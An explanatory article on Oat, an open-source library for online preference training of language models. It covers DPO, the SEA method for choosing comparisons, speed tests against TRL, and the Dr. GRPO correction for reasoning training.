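# Oat: Sea AI Lab's library for training language models on online feedback

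## What Oat is and how its parts work together

Oat is an open-source Python library for training large language models on feedback that arrives during training. Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen, Xinyi Wan, Chao Du, Wee Sun Lee and Min Lin released it on 20 October 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. It comes from Sea AI Lab in Singapore, the research group of the internet company Sea Limited, but according to its documentation it is not an official Sea product. The name is short for "online alignment". Alignment here means training a model to give responses that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer.

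A researcher gives Oat a language model, a set of prompts and a source of feedback. Oat then repeatedly generates responses with the model, has them judged and updates the model. Oat's documentation, *OAT* (Liu, Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2024), traces the library to a research project on SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment), a method that chooses which responses to compare so that training needs fewer judgements. Later versions also train models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

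### Learning from comparisons

Given a prompt $x$, a language model gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Researchers call the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Training can start from a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text, or from a model that has also been trained on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). Oat's first experiments started from fine-tuned models that could already summarise Reddit posts.

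People find it hard to score a response on a scale and fairly easy to say which of two they like better. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality $r^\star(x,y)$ and that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r^\star(x,y)-r^\star(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses of equal quality split the votes evenly. A quality gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. A *reward model* is a second network that estimates this hidden quality from comparisons. The most common type is the Bradley-Terry model, according to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each pair with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, its training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-))$, which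 raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy then learns to produce responses with high scores, under a penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

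The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on comparisons between responses like those the reference policy writes. Its scores are unreliable for very different responses, so maximizing those scores can produce a bad policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without the separate reward model. For any fixed reward function the objective above has a known optimum: take $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. When a judge compares two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. So the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward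 in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the value in Oat's first experiments, and training has made the preferred response ten times as likely as it was and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the bracket is about 0.46 and the loss about 0.49. The gradient from each pair is scaled by a factor that shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly, from 0.5 at the start to 0.39 in this example.

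### Offline, iterative and online training

The DPO loss does not depend on where or when the pair of responses was generated. In *offline* training, someone collects all the comparisons beforehand, often between responses that a different model wrote, and the policy trains on that fixed dataset. This takes few resources and is stable. But the policy changes as it trains, so the comparisons soon cover text it would no longer write and provide no feedback on its new behavior, good or bad.

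*Online* training closes that gap by repeating a loop in which the current policy writes responses, a judge compares them, and the policy is updated before it writes the next ones. *Iterative* training is in between, with a few rounds and a very large batch in each.

Hugging Face, which makes many of the standard open-source tools for language models, has published some evidence that the difference matters. Its library TRL has a trainer for online DPO, and the *Online DPO Trainer* page compares online and offline training on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against human-written ones. The online model had the higher win rate at all three sizes: 54.2% against 42.2% at 1 billion parameters, 74.6% against 51.7% at 2.8 billion, and 79.6% against 70.1% at 6.9 billion. These gaps are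 wide, but the page gives no error bars, and the online runs took their labels from a reward model, so timing may not be the only thing that differed.

By 2024, several groups had proposed methods that choose which responses to compare. The mathematics behind these methods typically describes a learner that picks a pair of responses, receives feedback on which is better, and updates its estimates before picking the next pair, repeating this many times. But in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) name five studies that ran only a few rounds of large batches, including one by several of Oat's authors. They attribute this to the lack of fast open-source software for online training.

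A few rounds are a poor test of a method designed to learn from each answer before asking the next question. Liu and colleagues limited their own experiments to 50,000 labelled pairs. Split into three rounds, that gives batches of nearly 17,000 pairs, and the method has to choose every pair in a batch before it sees any of that batch's labels. If it has not yet established whether the judge prefers short summaries, it may use thousands of comparisons to test this when the first hundred would have been enough. Batches of 128, the size Oat's developers used, give about 390 rounds. After only three rounds, the method has had so few chances to learn from feedback that neither its success nor its failure is much evidence about the theory. The same obstacle made it hard to compare the methods with each other, and some studies settled for the simplest iterative baselines.

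### One batch through the system

Online training is slow mostly because of the steps before any learning happens. The policy writes its responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and then a person or another large model has to judge them. Liu and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning on games, where the simulated game is often slower than the learner and engineers run many copies of it in parallel. They borrowed that arrangement for Oat, which splits the work among three kinds of process: *actors* generate responses, an *oracle* supplies the feedback, and a *learner* updates the weights.

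Oat divides each batch of prompts among the actors. Each actor holds a copy of the policy inside vLLM, an open-source engine for fast text generation. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and these results quickly fill a GPU's memory. According to Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* guide, vLLM's PagedAttention keeps them in small, scattered blocks instead of one long stretch, as an operating system does with virtual memory, which wastes less space and so speeds up generation. An actor samples two responses to each prompt for plain online DPO, while for SEA it samples twenty and picks two.

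The oracle then receives the prompt with its two responses and picks the preferred one. Oat stores the result as a triple (prompt, preferred response, rejected response) and passes it to the learner.

The learner computes the DPO loss, or another loss the researcher has chosen, and takes one optimisation step. Memory limits this step too. With the usual optimiser and mixed-precision arithmetic, training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a model of 6.9 billion parameters needs about 110 GB before it has processed any text. The GPUs in Oat's speed test had 40 GB each. DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library, spreads this load across GPUs using a family of strategies called ZeRO. ZeRO-2 divides the optimiser's records and the gradients among the GPUs and leaves a full copy of the weights on each. ZeRO-3 also divides the weights, which saves more memory but forces the GPUs to exchange pieces of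 the model whenever they run it.

After every optimisation step, the learner broadcasts its new weights to all the actors, and the next batch starts. This broadcast makes the training strictly online, since each batch of responses comes from the newest policy. It was also a nuisance to build in 2024. Developers of training libraries had each been writing their own additions to vLLM for receiving and loading weights, according to the announcement of a standard interface for this (vLLM, 2026).

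Oat uses three smaller tools to connect its parts. Mosec runs the oracle's reward model as a network service. It groups requests that arrive close together into one batch for the GPU and runs several copies of the model in parallel. Launchpad, from DeepMind, lets a programmer describe the actors, learner and oracle as parts of a single distributed program, which it then starts and connects. Plasma is a shared-memory store where one process can put a block of data for another to read, which is much faster than sending the data over a network connection. These tools reduce the time the GPUs spend waiting and don't affect what the policy learns.

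### Where the feedback comes from

Human annotators are too slow and expensive for hundreds of rounds of experiments, so most of Oat's oracles simulate a judge. *OAT* lists four sources of feedback.

The feedback that takes the least compute comes from a rule written as an ordinary function, which needs no second model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the function compares the model's final answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this a *verifiable reward*.

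A small reward model can run inside the actor's process, which reduces the hardware needed for a quick trial to two GPUs. This lets a student test an idea before asking for a cluster.

Larger reward models run remotely, served through Mosec, on whatever machines are free. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, on 16 A100 GPUs on a separate server. All concurrent training runs shared this reward model, and each run used eight GPUs of its own for its actors and learner.

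The last option is to use a general language model as the judge. Oat sends the two responses to OpenAI's API to be compared. Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini and got noisier learning curves than with the reward model, which always picks the same response from a given pair. They suggest that the judge's randomness caused the noise. Human judges are not perfectly consistent either, so the noisier test is arguably more realistic.

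A researcher who wants another kind of judge writes a new Python class, since Oat's code consists of modular classes that users inherit and modify. An oracle only has to take prompts and responses and return scores or verdicts. For example, a team that wants summaries of under fifty words can start from an existing oracle class and replace the part that computes the judgement with a function that counts words and returns 1 or 0. The actors and the rest of the loop stay the same. Reinforcement learning can use these scores directly, but DPO needs a winner and a loser, so it learns nothing from two summaries that both score 1.

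Because the oracle stays available throughout the run, Oat can also query it for evaluation at any point, so the researcher can track win rates during training without saving the model and testing it separately. When one reward model both labels the training pairs and grades the results, a rising win rate shows that the policy is learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, but not whether people would prefer them too.

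### The speed test against TRL

Liu and colleagues compared the training speed of Oat with that of TRL's online DPO trainer as it stood in 2024. They followed TRL's examples, using the TL;DR data, Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and reward models of the same three sizes. Both libraries ran under matching settings on one machine with eight 40 GB A100 GPUs. They measured the time to train on a batch of 128 samples, averaged over ten batches.

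Oat can arrange its processes on eight GPUs in several ways, two of which were used in the test. In one layout, every GPU runs an actor, a copy of the oracle and a share of the learner. All eight GPUs generate, then all eight label, then all eight learn, so little of the hardware sits idle. But everything has to fit in memory at once, and Liu and colleagues used this layout only for the 1-billion-parameter model. The other layout gives four GPUs to the actors and oracle and four to the learner. It leaves room for larger models, but hardware sits idle because the learner waits for new comparisons while the actors work, and the actors wait for new weights while the learner works. Letting the actors continue with slightly outdated weights could fix this, but Liu and colleagues leave that for future work.

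With the split layout, Oat was faster than TRL at every size. The largest gap was at 2.8 billion parameters, where Oat cut the time per batch by a factor of 2.5. Most of the speedup came from generating responses with vLLM, which TRL did not use. At 6.9 billion parameters, Oat was also faster at labelling. TRL had to use ZeRO-3 to avoid running out of memory, which slowed its reward model, while Oat's oracle could keep a whole reward model on each of its GPUs.

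Learning took longer in Oat than in TRL because the split layout leaves only half the GPUs for it. For the smallest model, which fits either layout, the shared layout was faster than the split one at every stage. Oat also spent considerable time sending weights from the learner to the actors, which TRL avoided by running everything in one process. Nvidia's NCCL was the faster of two communication libraries, but it worked only with vLLM versions older than 0.4.3, which might not support newer models, and it did not work with the shared layout. The recommended setup was the split layout, with NCCL where possible.

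Oat's developers ran this test themselves and published the scripts. It measured speed over ten batches, not how well the models learned. Because so much of Oat's advantage came from vLLM, it was unlikely to last once TRL adopted vLLM too, which happened within months. In January 2025 Quentin Gallouédec, a maintainer of TRL, reported that generation with vLLM was "2.2x faster" than without it, in a comment preserved in Hugging Face's *trl metrics*. He did not name the trainer, and the figure is not strictly comparable with Oat's 2.5, but it is of similar size. By version 0.8.0, vLLM's *Transformers Reinforcement Learning* page listed the option to use vLLM with TRL's online DPO trainer specifically.

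The 2.5 figure therefore describes late 2024 and is a poor guide for choosing between the two libraries today. TRL now lists online DPO among its experimental features, and setting `use_vllm=True` turns on generation with vLLM. TRL also offers much the same choice of layouts as Oat did. In colocate mode, the default, vLLM shares the training GPUs and competes with the learner for memory. In server mode, vLLM runs on its own GPUs, and the trainer sends it the updated weights after each step. The example in Hugging Face's *Speeding Up Training* guide splits an eight-GPU machine into four GPUs for generation and four for training, and uses NCCL to transfer the weights.

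## Choosing which responses to compare: Thompson sampling and SEA

Plain online DPO sends the oracle whatever two responses the policy generates. Sometimes the two are nearly identical, or one is so much worse that the oracle's choice is easy to predict. The policy then learns little from the label, which costs as much as a useful one when people supply the labels. SEA, the method for which Liu and colleagues built Oat, tries to pick pairs whose labels will be more informative.

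### Alignment as a dueling bandit

Liu and colleagues treat the problem as a *contextual dueling bandit*. In the basic bandit problem, named after an old term for a slot machine, "one-armed bandit", a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two at once and learns only which did better. "Contextual" means that the best choice depends on a situation that changes from round to round, which for a language model is the prompt $x$. The learner picks two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and a judge prefers one of them. The judge is noisy, so the same pair could get the opposite verdict another time.

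*Regret* measures how much worse the two responses are than the best one available, $y^\star$. For a single round it is

$$R = P(y^\star \succ y) + P(y^\star \succ y') - 1,$$

where $P(y^\star \succ y)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y^\star$ to $y$. If both responses are as good as the best one, each probability is one half and the regret is zero. If the best response would beat one of them 60% of the time and the other 80% of the time, the regret is 0.4.

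The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a single hidden quality $r^\star(x,y)$. This rules out circular preferences, in which a judge usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, leaving no best response to aim for. Regret is then the quality of the best response minus the average quality of the two being compared, and the learner only has to estimate one function, $r^\star$.

Whether the learner should minimise regret depends on who provides the labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user came for help and has to read both, so every bad answer does some harm, and the learner should keep the total regret over all rounds low. Bandit theorists call this setting *explore and exploit*. Paid annotators don't mind reading bad answers, so only the final model matters. The aim is to get a good model from as few labels as possible, which theorists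 call *best arm identification*, and the learner can include a poor response if the verdict will be informative. Liu and colleagues concentrated on this second setting because they think most practitioners face it.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a way to choose under uncertainty. The learner maintains a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the labels so far. For each prompt, it draws one function at random from this distribution and picks the response that function scores highest. Early in training, the plausible functions differ widely, so the learner tries varied responses. As labels accumulate, the functions become more alike and the learner settles on good responses, without anyone having to decide in advance how much it should explore.

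This gives the first response of the pair. To serve users, the learner draws again and takes the new function's favourite, repeating until it gets a different response. Both responses are then plausible candidates for the best. For paid annotators, it takes the response $b$ with the largest

$$\mathrm{Var}_r\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,b)\big)\big],$$

which is how much the predicted probability that $y$ beats $b$ varies across the plausible reward functions. If they all predict the same probability, the variance is zero and the label would not help to tell them apart. The annotator setting needs its own rule because ordinary Thompson sampling can spend a long time on responses that it already knows to be good, when some less familiar response might be better.

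No one can run Thompson sampling exactly for a language model. There is no practical way to compute a probability distribution over all the reward functions that a large transformer could represent. Finding the highest-scoring response is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ different texts of 50 tokens, which is too many to search. Even if both steps worked, the developer would have a distribution over reward functions and would still need a model that generates responses.

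### How SEA approximates it

SEA replaces the distribution with an ensemble of 20 reward models. To save compute, the models share one frozen transformer of 0.4 billion parameters and differ only in their heads, which are small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each. The heads start from different random weights and train on the oracle's labels. Their scores become similar where the labels provide enough evidence and continue to differ elsewhere. To draw a reward function, SEA picks a head at random.

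A penalty stops the heads from becoming too alike by pulling each one toward its own starting weights $\phi_k^0$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{20}\Big(\mathcal{L}_r(\phi_k)+\lambda\,\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^0\rVert\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Liu and colleagues' Equation 8 has a minus sign before the penalty, which must be a misprint. Minimising that version would push the heads as far as possible from their initial weights, but the accompanying text describes a pull toward those weights. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), SEA's closest forerunner, used a similar ensemble to choose comparisons and has a plus sign in the corresponding place.

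SEA samples 20 responses from the current policy and picks both members of the pair from those, rather than searching all possible texts. This works well only if the policy tends to write responses that individual heads score highly, so SEA trains the policy partly on labels from the heads. The oracle labels all of the first 1,000 samples and about 70% of the pairs after that, and a randomly chosen head labels the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label, using DPO or a similar loss. Labels from the heads need no oracle queries, so they also give the policy more training data for the same number of queries. The heads themselves train only on the oracle's labels.

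Suppose that three heads score three candidate summaries like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Head 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Head 3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Heads 1 and 3 rank A first and head 2 ranks B first, so A has a two-in-three chance of becoming the first response. If A is chosen, the user-serving rule keeps drawing heads until it draws head 2, then adds B. The annotator rule instead chooses the second response by comparing the variance of the heads' estimates. The heads give A a 52%, 45% and 55% chance of beating B, a variance of about 0.002. They give A a 62%, 98% and 89% chance of beating C, a variance of about 0.023, so the rule picks C. No head ranks C first, and a user would probably be annoyed to get it, but the heads' estimates of how bad it is differ, and a label would help to settle that.

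### The experiments

Liu and colleagues presented SEA at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. They used the same Reddit posts and three Pythia sizes as in the speed test, kept to their budget of 50,000 labels, and ran every experiment with three random seeds. They compared SEA with offline training, plain online training, and two earlier methods that explore. APL (active preference learning), by William Muldrew and colleagues, selects prompts where the policy's output is most uncertain, then selects response pairs with a large gap between the rewards that DPO implies. XPO (exploratory preference optimization), by Tengyang Xie and colleagues, adds an optimistic term to the DPO loss that steers the policy toward unfamiliar responses that might be good, but doesn't change how pairs are chosen.

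APL and XPO depend on DPO, but SEA can use other losses, and Liu and colleagues also tried it with IPO and SLiC. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus the same amount for the rejected response. DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, keeps falling as $h$ grows, but more and more slowly. IPO's loss, $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, is lowest when $h$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$. SLiC's loss, $\max(0,1-\beta h)$, falls until $h$ reaches $1/\beta$ and then stays at zero.

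SEA had a higher win rate than offline and plain online training at all three model sizes and with all three losses. It gained most with DPO, reaching the same win rate as plain online DPO with between a fifth and a half of the queries. APL saved many queries at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion. XPO helped slightly on the smallest model but not on the larger ones.

To find out where the gain came from, Liu and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter version with parts of SEA removed. Choosing pairs with the ensemble was enough to beat passive sampling, and also training the policy on the ensemble's labels improved performance further. They then tried leaving the policy fixed and using the learned heads to pick the best of several responses, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done with Google's Gemini Nano. In that earlier work, Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as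 many queries to match the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000. But in Liu and colleagues' test, performance with the fixed policy stopped improving once the heads had converged, because the heads can only choose among the responses the policy writes.

The two rules for choosing the second response behaved as the theory predicts. The user-serving rule produced the best responses during training, and a third rule, which picks the most uncertain pair, produced the worst. The annotator rule produced the best final policy, followed by the pure-uncertainty rule and then the user-serving rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that two similarly good responses also give DPO a weaker training signal.

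When GPT-4o mini replaced the reward model as judge, SEA still learned fastest and finished highest, but APL and XPO swapped places. Plain online DPO overtook APL, which had started fast, but finished behind XPO. Because the order of APL and XPO depended on the judge, these results give little basis for choosing between them.

None of these experiments used human labels. In the main ones, the same reward model judged responses during training and graded the results, so the saving in queries measures how quickly the policy learns that model's preferences. A method that learns a judge's preferences faster will presumably learn its mistakes faster too. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online DPO to train policies against a weak judge, a small DeBERTa reward model. Some of these policies won over 90% of their comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks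 fell by more than 10 points. SEA's oracle was a much stronger model, but Liu and colleagues reported only win rates, on one narrow task.

### SEA under another judge

The best outside check comes from a group with a competing method. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, ran SEA on three more recent models with general instructions as prompts. The same reward model as in Liu and colleagues' work supplied the labels, but GPT-4 Turbo graded the final models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for judges' fondness for long answers. These are the final win rates, with the number of oracle queries in brackets:

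| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

SEA beat online DPO on all three models with about 30% fewer labels. But the online DPO figures and the whole Llama-3-8B column come from single runs, and on Llama-3.2-1B online DPO had reached 10.2% before falling. Singhal and colleagues also tested the Llama-3-8B models on Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge. After a correction for style, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and the untrained starting model ranked above two of the three baselines. SEA's advantage seems to hold with a different judge, but it is too small to show up in every test.

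SEA also uses more compute, mostly to generate the extra responses. Three runs on Llama-3.2-1B took about 170 GPU-hours with SEA and 67 with online DPO, but SEA used 56,100 fewer oracle labels. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the extra compute cost less than half a cent for each label saved. A human annotator would charge more than that to compare two responses, but a reward model can do it for that price, so the extra compute is harder to justify when the oracle is itself a model.

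### Later methods and doubts

SEA takes prompts in the order they arrive and uses a weighted coin flip to decide which pairs to send to the oracle. Both choices can waste labels. Nirjhar Das and colleagues showed in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that picking prompts uniformly at random can leave the policy a constant distance from the best one when the budget is small. AERO replaces the coin flip with a vote, in which each of 20 heads picks the best of the 20 candidates. Singhal and colleagues compute the entropy of the votes, which is 0 if they are unanimous and 0.64 for a split like the one in the table of A, B and C. They send prompts with high entropy to the oracle and use the ensemble to label the rest.

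In the three Llama-3.2-1B runs, this used about 40% fewer oracle queries than SEA. AERO did worse at every label budget when Singhal and colleagues chose the same share of prompts for the oracle at random instead of by the vote. They also checked 6,381 of the ensemble's labels. Only 76.4% matched the oracle's, but the labels were still useful. SEA's heads probably label less accurately, because they label uncertain pairs as well.

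Google DeepMind has reported a larger reduction in the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs of responses chosen for the variance of their predicted preference. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. The paper puts the gains in earlier work, including SEA's, at two to five times. This comparison is a little unfair to SEA, because SEA's gain is measured against plain online DPO, while DeepMind's is measured against offline training and so includes whatever the model gained from going online. Asghari and colleagues also trained the policy on a reward model's scores, and report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive. Their labels were simulated too.

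Other researchers doubt that choosing pairs helps much. Oh and colleagues compared APL with random pairs in online DPO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters and with judges ranging from DeBERTa to GPT-5. APL gave no reliable gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per update. They attribute this to modern models' responses already being varied and informative enough that a random pair is a good one. APL did prevent some collapses in general ability when they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found that APL did better than random selection on one model and worse on another. They suspect the problem is that APL prefers pairs with large reward gaps, which a model with good reward estimates already orders correctly, so the labels add nothing. Their own method selects pairs whose gradients differ from those of pairs already labelled.

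Neither group tested SEA, which measures uncertainty differently, by how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Still, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, APL's advantage had already faded as models got larger, and they did not test SEA above 6.9 billion parameters.

A result from ETH Zurich is closer to SEA's design. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 open models, selected pairs by various rules and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each finished dataset. Random pairs raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.046. Double Thompson sampling, the rule SEA uses when serving users, raised it by 0.023, and picking the most uncertain pair raised it by 0.016. Two new rules designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality raised it by 0.127 and 0.120. Thompson sampling had paired good responses with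 other good responses, which gave DPO too little contrast to learn from.

SEA's annotator rule was not among those tested, and the training was offline. But the finding suggests that the rule may skip pairs that are useful for training the policy. If the earlier example included a summary D that all three heads scored at −5, they would all predict that A beats D about 99.9% of the time. The variance would be practically zero, so SEA would not select D. An annotator's label for this pair would add almost no information, but the pair may be very good for training the policy. The heads' prediction can serve as the label, so no paid annotation is needed. AERO does roughly this. Where the heads agree on a prompt, it picks the pair they are most confident about and trains the policy on their label, which may explain part of its lead over SEA.

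## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: Dr. GRPO and Oat-Zero

SEA is designed to use fewer labels because someone has to judge every pair. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can easily check the model's result, so there is no need to limit feedback. This kind of verifiable reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound argument. But it makes it possible to train a model on thousands of problems, and in 2025 Oat's developers began to study what a model learns from that training.

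This work was prompted by R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later described the method in *Nature*. During training, accuracy rose, responses got much longer, and the model started going back over its own steps, once writing of an "aha moment". Many researchers took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reflect.

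Oat's developers published a short pilot study of this idea in February 2025. A month later, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented a fuller analysis, a corrected training objective and a set of trained models. Both releases are called Oat-Zero.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict the reward that a half-finished response will earn. That network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it by sampling a group of $G$ responses to the same question and comparing their rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Each response gets an *advantage*,

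$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that one of four responses is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in a response shares its advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximising

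$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\Big)\right].$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in that response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy. Liu and colleagues omit the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy, because a rule that checks answers stays accurate however much the policy changes.

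### Two biases and their correction

The aim of the training is to maximise the expected reward. The gradient of that quantity is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})\,\big(R(x,y)-B\big)\right].$$

The sum appears because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. The *baseline* $B$ reduces noise and can be any number that doesn't depend on the token chosen, because its average contribution is $B\,\nabla_\theta\sum\pi_\theta=B\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$. GRPO uses the group's mean reward, which depends slightly on the response because it includes that response's own reward. But subtracting it gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the other responses' mean reward, and the learning rate absorbs that constant.

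So the gradient justifies the numerator of GRPO's advantage but does not include division by $|y_i|$ or by the standard deviation. Each division changes what the policy learns.

Dividing by length makes GRPO favour longer responses among wrong answers. Suppose that two of the wrong responses in the example have 100 and 1,000 tokens. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but GRPO penalises each token of the longer one only a tenth as much. Among correct answers, GRPO favours shorter responses because their tokens get a larger boost.

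Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. With eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. Relative to the true gradient, GRPO therefore gives the nearly unsolved question 1.5 times the weight of the evenly split one. A question that the policy gets right seven times out of eight receives the same extra weight.

Even with the division, an evenly split question produces a larger update than an extreme one, other things being equal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, gives the mistaken impression that GRPO learns most from extreme questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the update for rewards of 0 and 1. It is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO, and to its square without the division. For the evenly split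 question above, that is 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it, compared with 0.33 and 0.11 for the other question, so GRPO only narrows the gap.

With large groups, GRPO effectively maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than $p$, the probability of a correct answer. A percentage point gained on a question with a 5% success rate counts 2.3 times as much as one gained at 50%. A developer might want this weighting, so "bias" here means a departure from maximising average accuracy, not necessarily a mistake.

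Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The code still divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, in place of each response's length, but this only rescales the gradient.

Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in PPO code. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but the code did in all five open-source projects they checked: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect this is a habit left over from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of equal length, so averaging over tokens means dividing by a constant.

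### What the correction changed

Liu and colleagues used Oat to train the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Both runs reached similar rewards, and responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO mostly prevented this, and the model trained with it gave much shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks. A comparison on a Llama model showed the same difference in length.

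Dr. GRPO therefore saves tokens but shows little sign of improving accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) supports this with a test of a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for GRPO, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

The length bias may not explain R1-Zero's long responses. Liu and colleagues measured responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero to 500 MATH questions. On average, wrong answers grew from 1,039 characters to 8,206 and correct ones from 621 to 4,965, both by a factor of about eight. The bias should have favored shorter correct answers. R1-Zero did solve harder questions, which need longer solutions, but that seems unlikely to explain an eightfold increase. The GRPO formula in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement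 learning* also divides by the standard deviation but not by response length. If DeepSeek's code matches its formula, R1-Zero never had the length bias.

### Which divisions later recipes keep

Another popular method from 2025, DAPO, also changes the division by length, but in a different way:

| | Length | Spread of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by each response's own length | Divides by the standard deviation |
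| DAPO | Divides by the total tokens in the group | Divides by the standard deviation and drops groups where it is zero |
| Dr. GRPO | Divides by a constant | No division |

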